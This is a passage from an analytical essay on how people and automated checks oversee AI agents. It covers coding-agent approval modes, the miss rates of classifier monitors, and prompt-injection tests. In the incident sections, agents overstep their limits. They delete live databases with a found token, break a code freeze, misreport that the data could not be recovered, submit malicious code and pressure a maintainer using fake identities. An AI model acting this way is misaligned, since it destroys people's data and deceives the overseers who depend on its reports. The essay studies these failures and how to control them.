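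A firm may also stop asking for careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model a worker whose careful effort always succeeds and whose minimal effort succeeds with probability *q*. If the firm can pay only for success, then to get careful effort it must offer at least the extra cost of that effort divided by 1 − *q*. If careful effort costs the worker $5 more and minimal effort fails a tenth of the time, the firm has to pay at least $50. If AI makes both kinds of work easier but helps the minimal kind more, so that the gap grows to $7, the minimum payment rises to $70.

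At some point the firm does better with a low-paid job that involves little checking, even if careful work would create more value in total. Sometimes both the firm and the worker end up worse off than before the AI arrived. These results depend on the assumption that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues base that assumption on studies of tasks such as writing and customer support, and supervising an agent could be different.

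### Planted test errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying people to find them. The incentive to check then depends much more on how many errors the company chooses to plant than on how many the AI makes.

In the refund example, suppose 1% of the items are planted errors and the reviewer pays a penalty *P* for each one they miss. They still gain about $0.16 per check from real errors, so they will check when

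1% × 80% × *P* + $0.16 > $0.50

which means that *P* must exceed about $42.50. As the agent's error rate approaches zero, the necessary penalty rises only to $62.50. The company can therefore keep reviewers checking at any error rate, although at 0.2% it would be buying checks that cost more than they save. The method makes more sense for an agent whose rare errors are very expensive.

A penalty for every miss is unfair to diligent reviewers. Someone who checks all 100 planted errors in a week and catches 80% of them will owe $850 for 20 misses that no reasonable effort would have prevented. Yin and colleagues avoid this by paying a bonus for each planted error that a person corrects. A company could also penalise only the misses beyond a normal number. A diligent reviewer would miss between 12 and 28 in most weeks, while one who skipped half the refunds would miss about 60. A week's results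 are therefore enough to identify a reviewer who rarely looks, but not to distinguish a slightly careless reviewer from an unlucky one.

Reviewers could avoid every penalty by stopping every refund, so the company also has to count false alarms. A less skilled reviewer needs a stronger incentive to check. Someone who would catch only half of the errors won't check until the penalty reaches $80.

If planted errors look artificial, reviewers can learn to spot them without checking anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest planting altered versions of correct outputs or past AI mistakes that people corrected. The reused mistakes are harder to tell from new ones, but they include only the kinds of error that people have already caught. This is a concern because planted targets in Becker and colleagues' letter searches mainly helped people find similar targets.

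Nobody has yet shown that this payment scheme works on real reviewers. Yin and colleagues tested it in simulations, where it cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. Their simulated workers all responded to incentives exactly as the theory assumes.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether real recruiters check less when the AI is better. In the study's starting model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good, and an AI's score gives the probability of that. The recruiter can follow the AI or pay a cost *C* to find out the truth, and a correct decision is worth 1. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability is between *C* and 1 − *C*, because outside that range the risk of a mistake is smaller than the cost.

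A more precise AI gives more extreme probabilities, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates. If the AI is useless, the recruiter investigates everyone and makes no mistakes, and if it is perfect there are no mistakes to find. Between these extremes, accuracy falls and then recovers. If half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1, the model gives these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Wrong final decisions |
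|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

The 85% AI leads to more wrong decisions than the 75% AI, but it saves so much work that the recruiter would consider it the better tool. An employer who cares about accuracy but not the recruiter's effort would disagree.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and had to pick the candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each had a correct answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters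 practised on the first 12 applications. The analysis used the other 32 and excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The recruiters clearly spent less time on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% one, but the evidence that they made worse decisions is weaker. The difference of one percentage point in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05).

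The results don't show that an employer should choose the worse AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time, so the AI would have done much better alone. They overruled it in about a quarter of cases, so roughly 70% of the decisions to overrule it must have been wrong. Spending more time checking would have helped only if they had also learned from it when to trust the AI.

The experiment gives even less reason to hold back a much stronger AI. The two imperfect systems were wrong in 15% and 25% of cases, while the refund agent is wrong in at most 1%. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI made the best decisions, and accuracy in the model also rises again as the AI approaches perfection.

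### Which cases to give to people

If people add value only in some cases, a company can automate the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to choose which cases to automate without testing every possible arrangement. It uses a curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the share of statements that people correctly classify as true or false when an AI tells them the probability of "true" is *x*. They call this a sufficient-statistic approach because the curve contains everything the designer needs to know about how people behave.

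The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. Its accuracy is then *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should automate a case when that figure is higher than *V*(*x*), people's accuracy when they see *x*, and give the case to a person otherwise. The shape of *V* also determines whether to show people the AI's prediction. If *V* is convex (curves upwards), people do better on average with the exact prediction than with a vaguer one. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or how the AI arrived at it.

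To estimate the curve, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. They could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. They also saw predictions of the probability that a statement was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access. When the predicted probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, improving on the AI's prediction. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI despite seeing its prediction. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was certain than when it was 50%.

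The curve was convex, so the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest along with its predictions. A second experiment with 2,000 new participants confirmed this. People were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's predictions and 72.3% with them, while the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. The best policy reached 74.9%. Accuracy was still 74.7% when people handled their share of the cases without seeing the predictions, so most of the benefit came from dividing up the work.

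The loss of effort did little harm here. People did worse than the AI mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise the accuracy of people who saw the predictions by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1 points.

Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate the effect of a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. The best division of work would give 13.9% of the statements to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's predictions, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Agarwal and colleagues also audited 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the database's official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

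These estimates measure accuracy but not people's time. For every 1,000 statements, people would have to examine 139 to get three or four more right. People took 47 seconds per statement in the first experiment, and at that rate each extra correct answer would take about half an hour of work.

A deployer can't apply the same cut-offs to an agent that makes payments, because the experiment counted every error equally. Even if an agent is 99.8% sure of a $10,000 payment and its confidence is well calibrated, a check that catches 80% of errors saves $16 on average. The deployer would have to base its own cut-offs on both the agent's confidence and the size of the loss.

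### How much checking firms buy

The economist Christian Catalini expects the cost of human checking to limit the use of AI much more widely. In his model, as MIT Sloan describes it, the cost of automating work falls quickly while the cost of verifying it barely changes. Firms then have a reason to use unchecked output, especially if other people bear part of the risk.

The checking condition explains why. Suppose customers bear $150 of the $200 loss from an error. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves the company and its customers $1.60 on average, but only $0.40 of that goes to the company, so it will skip the check. Making the company liable for the customers' losses would restore its reason to check. Catalini advises policymakers to ensure that firms build verification into their use of AI, for instance by investing in tools that monitor its output. Catalini also doubts that limiting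 AI to assisting people would survive competition.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose owners decide how much AI capacity to buy and how much to spend on verification, such as hidden tests that stop an agent getting credit for code that only appears to work. In this model, if firms face no common risk, society would be better off with a small coordinated cut in verification from the level they choose. If they do face one, verification also makes losses less likely. Even when more verification alone wouldn't help, society would gain if firms moved a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. They would produce about as much useful output with fewer agents, and those agents would waste less of their capacity on work that only looks good.

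## Approval prompts, plan reviews and automated checks

The best evidence of how people oversee a running agent comes from coding agents, because their developers can record each action an agent proposes and how the user responds. Much of this evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude Code reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer.

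Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can now also approve a plan for the whole task, let the agent run and interrupt it if necessary, or have a second AI model approve its actions. Whichever they choose, they can still inspect the finished work.

### Approving one action at a time

An approval prompt shows the user one command before it runs, and a single command can be hard to judge out of context. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds scratch files or the only copy of a customer's records.

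Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were harmful. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all prompts switched off.

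If a user approves a command out of habit and the command does damage, the log will still show that a human authorised it.

### Approving a plan

In plan mode, Claude Code studies the project and proposes what to do, normally editing nothing until the user agrees. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of prompts for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans, which is plausible because a plan comes once per task and describes the work in terms the user cares about. Plans are also quick to check. If a plan takes two minutes to read and leads to 40 commands, the review averages three seconds per command.

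But rejecting a plan is different from refusing a command. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them tell the agent what to change. Many may just have wanted a different approach. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful steps people catch in plans, so the 39% can't be used as a catch rate.

Plan reviews miss harm that comes from a detail the plan leaves out. "Delete old test branches" sounds sensible, but the damage depends on which branches the agent counts as old. When users approve a plan, they also choose whether to review each subsequent edit themselves or leave that to the software.

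### Watching and interrupting

A user who lets the agent act freely sees its work as it happens and can stop it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message from the user and next stopping.

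Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but do so differently. New users approve actions beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical, writing in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the same numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience but rises by only four turns in a hundred.

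The figures show that experienced users oversee the agent differently from new users, but not that they oversee it as much. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing an approval prompt instead of interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

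Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time made new users more likely to approve actions one by one. To find out whether oversight got better or worse, Anthropic would have to measure the share of harmful actions each group stopped.

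Interrupting works well against slow mistakes, such as ten minutes spent rewriting the wrong part of a program, but badly against a command that deletes a folder in less than a second. Anthropic's study supports the view that many experienced users prefer not to approve every action. Anthropic, which sells the agent, goes further and argues from the findings that regulators shouldn't require people to do so.

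### Reviewing finished work

Users object far more often after the agent has finished than while it is working. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46%. These users were clearly paying attention to the results, though an AI model classified their replies, and people who publish their logs may not be typical.

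Users may still have missed errors that don't show when a program runs. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as they did in other sessions. Yet a scanning tool found that this code introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as code that people and agents wrote together. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the lack of human involvement may not be the cause.

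A better display might help people find such errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, so the results may not carry over to programming.

In the first study, participants used the standard display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

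The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. People reviewing a plan could make the same mistake, because a sensible list of steps doesn't show whether the agent will carry them out properly.

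In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the standard display and linked each item to its supporting evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, only slightly more than the 35 of 48 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

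With so few participants, even the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have evened out the results. Confidence probably rose because a supervisor who sees a green tick has less reason to open the evidence behind it. The researchers prepared the checklists from the agent's own record of its work, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a tick.

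### Letting software approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that are destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Low-risk actions, such as reading files and making ordinary edits within the project, skip this check. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, so the user may not need to step in. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar feature that blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and the company reports that it interrupts the user in about 7% of chats.

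Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many users therefore have automated supervision that they never chose, although they can switch it off.

To justify the change, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

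Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the decline, or testers may have needed stronger signs of danger to flag a command after a long run of harmless ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case part of the decline reflects differences between testers.

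Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automated check's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused six of them. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's.

The testers probably did worse than a programmer with something to lose would, because the code wasn't theirs and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do real harm. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Even if real stakes tripled their catch rate, it would reach 41%, less than half that of the automated check.

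The experiment is good evidence that the check beats people who approve out of habit, at least for obvious dangers. It doesn't show that the check beats someone who reads every command before it runs on their own production system. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it reports no false alarm rate for the check or the people, even though a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

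Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The stakes in these sessions were real, but the evidence can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where more can be damaged. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if the check had prevented nothing.

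Anthropic also had outside firms test the check against deliberate attacks. The check missed 12% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after improvements. Trajectory Labs tried to redirect the agent with malicious instructions in material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguards off, so that result is mostly due to the models.

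### Overreaching actions and missing limits

An agent can do harm while trying to help, even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports a test on 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded what an employee had authorised. The automated check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user.

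Some of the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action, so people had caught at least those. Anthropic wrote that the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice fits the evidence, and it may also improve human review, because people who see only a few prompts have less chance to form a habit of approving them. But even the testers who met the dangerous command early caught it only 17% of the time, so having few prompts isn't enough by itself.

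A careful user also has information that the software lacks. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete old test files and forgets to mention that a colleague keeps files in the same place. The programmer might recognise the colleague's name in an approval prompt, but an automated check may have no information to indicate that those files shouldn't be deleted.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting files. Many of the requests left some limits unstated. The agents' automated checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in the agent's tool output.

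Yang and colleagues then added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change and reran the checks on the same actions. Because a check can give different results for the same action, they also repeated the test with the original requests.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
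| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of mistake, which changing the threshold alone can't do. It also changed what the agents tried to do. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope action. Using a stronger model for the check didn't consistently improve results.

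The tasks came from a deliberately ambiguous collection, so the miss rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The added statements came from the answer key, whereas someone configuring a system has to think of every limit in advance and will leave some out. Yang and colleagues also didn't test people on the same actions, so we don't know how many a careful user would have stopped.

An agent could discover unstated limits by asking the user. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic says auto mode also nudges Claude Code to keep working without stopping for such questions. This saves the user time, but it removes one chance for the user to say whose files to leave alone.

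### Who sets the threshold and who answers for misses

A person who approves actions decides how suspicious a command has to look before they refuse it, but if the developer's software approves actions instead, the developer makes most of that decision for every user.

The March test shows the developer's trade-off between missing overreaching actions and blocking ordinary ones. Claude Code's check has two stages, a quick filter and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower review cut blocked ordinary actions to 0.4% but raised missed overreaching actions to 17%. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were overreaching, the slower review would let about one more of them through and avoid about 810 false blocks.

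That may be a good trade-off for most programmers, since a false block often requires little more than another attempt. A bank whose agent can alter payment records might prefer the 810 false blocks. The bank can forbid particular commands, require a person's approval for them or turn auto mode off. According to Anthropic, it can also list the code repositories, storage and web domains that it trusts. But Anthropic sets the default checking model and can override it. Users can't change the rule that the agent goes back to asking a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

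Responsibility for a harmful action that the automated check approves therefore depends on why the check approved it. If it allowed the deletion of a colleague's files because nobody had said they were off limits, whoever configured the system may have had the best chance to prevent it. The developer has a weaker defence if the user did state the limit. In one of the Codex tests with limits stated, the check rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons for nearly all 16 approvals included that the action was reversible or small in scale. Whoever wrote the approval rules decided how much a small risk could make up for missing permission.

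A deployer that ignores the advice to have a person review high-stakes changes takes on some of the responsibility. Anthropic warns users that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Before people can switch off the checks altogether, a one-time dialogue box requires them to accept responsibility for what the agent does. People whose sessions start in auto mode by default see only a notice with a link to the documentation, so it is harder to argue that they knowingly accepted the risk that its check would miss something.

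Users also can't easily discover what the check misses. Claude Code lists most of the actions it has blocked so that the user can approve them by hand, but it runs any action that the check wrongly approves. Users will notice and complain about false blocks more readily than misses, which pressures the developer to make the check more lenient. The developer can compare misses across thousands of sessions, so it may know for months about a kind of error that each user encounters only once.

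## Failures of software agents and who was blamed

In the best-documented failures of software agents, nobody was reviewing the harmful action when it ran. The damage depended on what the agent could access and what people could undo afterwards.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, the agent had a problem with a login and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage disk that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

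To do this, the agent needed a token, a key that lets a program send commands to an account. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to PocketOS's account with Railway, the company that hosted its data. In nine seconds, one command deleted the live database and, as far as Crane could tell, every backup from the previous three months.

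On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and by 29 April it had recovered the data.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that hadn't worked and Railway for deleting live data without a confirmation or a delay. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. On his own company's role, he wrote that it would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

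Railway accepted some of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Crane wrote that every token gave full access and that none could be limited to one environment, resource or type of operation. Abdelwahab contradicts this by describing tokens limited to a single project or environment. But he doesn't mention one that could manage domains without being able to delete volumes, so he doesn't answer Crane's complaint about operations.

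Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that the deletion was permanent and pointed to the warning about this in the documentation.

### The Replit code freeze

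In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin spent 12 days building an application with Replit's coding agent. During the project, the agent deleted his live database, although he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change first. The agent was working in development, but the development database was not separate from the live one.

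The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. He tried it and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. Lemkin wrote that Replit "went rogue". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and didn't blame the customer. He offered a refund and promised a post-mortem. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

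### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people running them. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, although they normally would.

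Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error". It said Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In a public reply, Amazon added that the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it.

Several outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, one lasting nearly six hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, an internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon replied that none of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

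The cost of the AI-related failure is uncertain. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a repost of Business Insider's reporting, describes an internal review of an incident on 2 March, when shoppers saw wrong delivery times. The review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor. Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty software deployment, and there is only weak evidence that AI contributed to it.

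### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, asking each agent to find protected data in a simulated network. In ten runs the agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of them. In the worst, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm.

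The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task made success within the rules appear impossible to the agent. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

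These settings don't fully explain what happened, because Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The difference suggests the model mattered too, although the runs weren't independent, since some agents used accounts that an earlier agent left behind.

Anthropic's first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about how to test capable agents safely. In October, the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) focused more on the model, examining what the runs revealed about Mythos 5. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports.

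Mythos 5 had often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulated copies of the test and found that the model's reasons for thinking this were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but weaker results. The model's stated belief that nobody was real is therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour.

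### Controls that limit the loss

PocketOS got its data back because a copy was stored where the agent's command couldn't reach it. This kind of protection works even when no check stops the error. In the expected-loss formula, it lowers the loss per error without changing the error rate or the catch rate.

Here an error counts from the moment the agent issues the wrong command, and the catch rate covers only checks of whether a command is right. A token that can't delete volumes isn't such a check, because it blocks good and bad deletions alike. With that token, the agent can make the same mistake with nobody watching and do almost no harm. Counting the blocked command as a catch would give the same total, but it would hide how much of the protection depends on someone paying attention.

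Suppose a company's agents wrongly delete a live database once a year. Losing the data for good costs $500,000, and a short outage followed by a full recovery costs $5,000.

| Protection | Catch rate | Average loss per uncaught error | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A reviewer who catches half | 50% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Recovery that works 95% of the time | 0% | $29,750 | $29,750 |
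| Recovery that always works | 0% | $5,000 | $5,000 |

A reviewer would have to catch 94% of the wrong deletions to match a recovery system that works 95% of the time. Neither the testers nor the automated check in Anthropic's experiment caught that large a share.

Most of the $29,750 expected loss comes from the 5% of cases in which recovery fails. A second backup that also fails 5% of the time would cut the expected loss to about $6,200 if the two failed independently, but it would help little if one command could delete both.

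Separating test and live systems limits the damage in the same way, since a mistake in a test database destroys only test data. But the separation has to cover every credential the agent can find, not only the one it was given. PocketOS's agent was working in the staging environment and still deleted live data, because it could read a file containing a more powerful token.

Spending limits do the same for payments. In the refund example, suppose that 19 of the week's 20 uncaught errors cost $100 each and one costs $2,100. A hard limit of $500 per refund lowers the average loss from $200 to $120 and the weekly loss from $4,000 to $2,400, although the agent and the reviewer still make as many mistakes as before. The limit fails if the agent can split a large refund into several small ones, so the company also needs a limit per customer.

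These controls don't get weaker when a reviewer checks a reliable agent less carefully. But a delay or a backup still requires somebody to notice the damage. A missing database is obvious within minutes, while a wrong price in a customer's contract could go unnoticed long after a 48-hour window has closed. Some actions also can't be reversed. The AI Security Institute could help remove what its agents had posted, but strangers had already received deceptive messages.

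### "User error" and "rogue AI"

Amazon argued that a person or any other tool with the same permissions as Kiro could have caused the same outage. That is true, but it shows only that the permissions were one cause. The outage also depended on Kiro choosing deletion, which an engineer fixing the same problem by hand might not have done. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates for work done with or without them.

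The term "user error" also doesn't identify which user made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role, and somebody else may have decided that agents didn't need a second person's approval. The Financial Times reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, a target that individual engineers didn't set. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". If that is true, managers bear more of the responsibility.

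In its reply about the shopping site, Amazon still called the cause user error and unrelated to AI, but added that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. An outdated wiki, a tool that passed on its contents, an engineer who trusted the tool and a system that let one change do wide damage all contributed. An engineer who opened the wiki page might have noticed how old it was.

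"Rogue AI" has the opposite weakness, because it attributes the whole failure to the agent's behaviour. The agents at PocketOS and Replit did break explicit instructions, so their behaviour was a cause. But those instructions were only text that the model was supposed to follow. Lemkin's code freeze would have held if Replit had removed the agent's permission to change the live database. Crane makes the same point about Cursor's rule against destructive commands, which nothing in Railway's system enforced.

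People who favour the "rogue AI" explanation often quote the agent. PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and Crane presented this as a confession. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model produces such an explanation afterwards, when questioned by someone who is usually upset, and it may not describe what led to the action. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was much easier to check than its own reasons. Investigators can use these explanations as leads but need to test them against the logs.

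### What a review should record

Reviewers who want to find causes before assigning blame would start with the exact instructions, the commands in order, and every permission that made them possible, including who granted each one and why. They would then ask, for each condition, whether the loss would have happened without it. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions, a delay on deletion or a different choice by the agent would have prevented most of the harm. Reviewers would also record what limited the damage, since the same luck may not recur.

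The record should also include earlier warnings. The thread of 13 April shows that Railway staff knew about the immediate deletions, which makes it harder to excuse the company as unaware of the danger. Looking for causes first provides the facts about knowledge and control needed to judge blame fairly.

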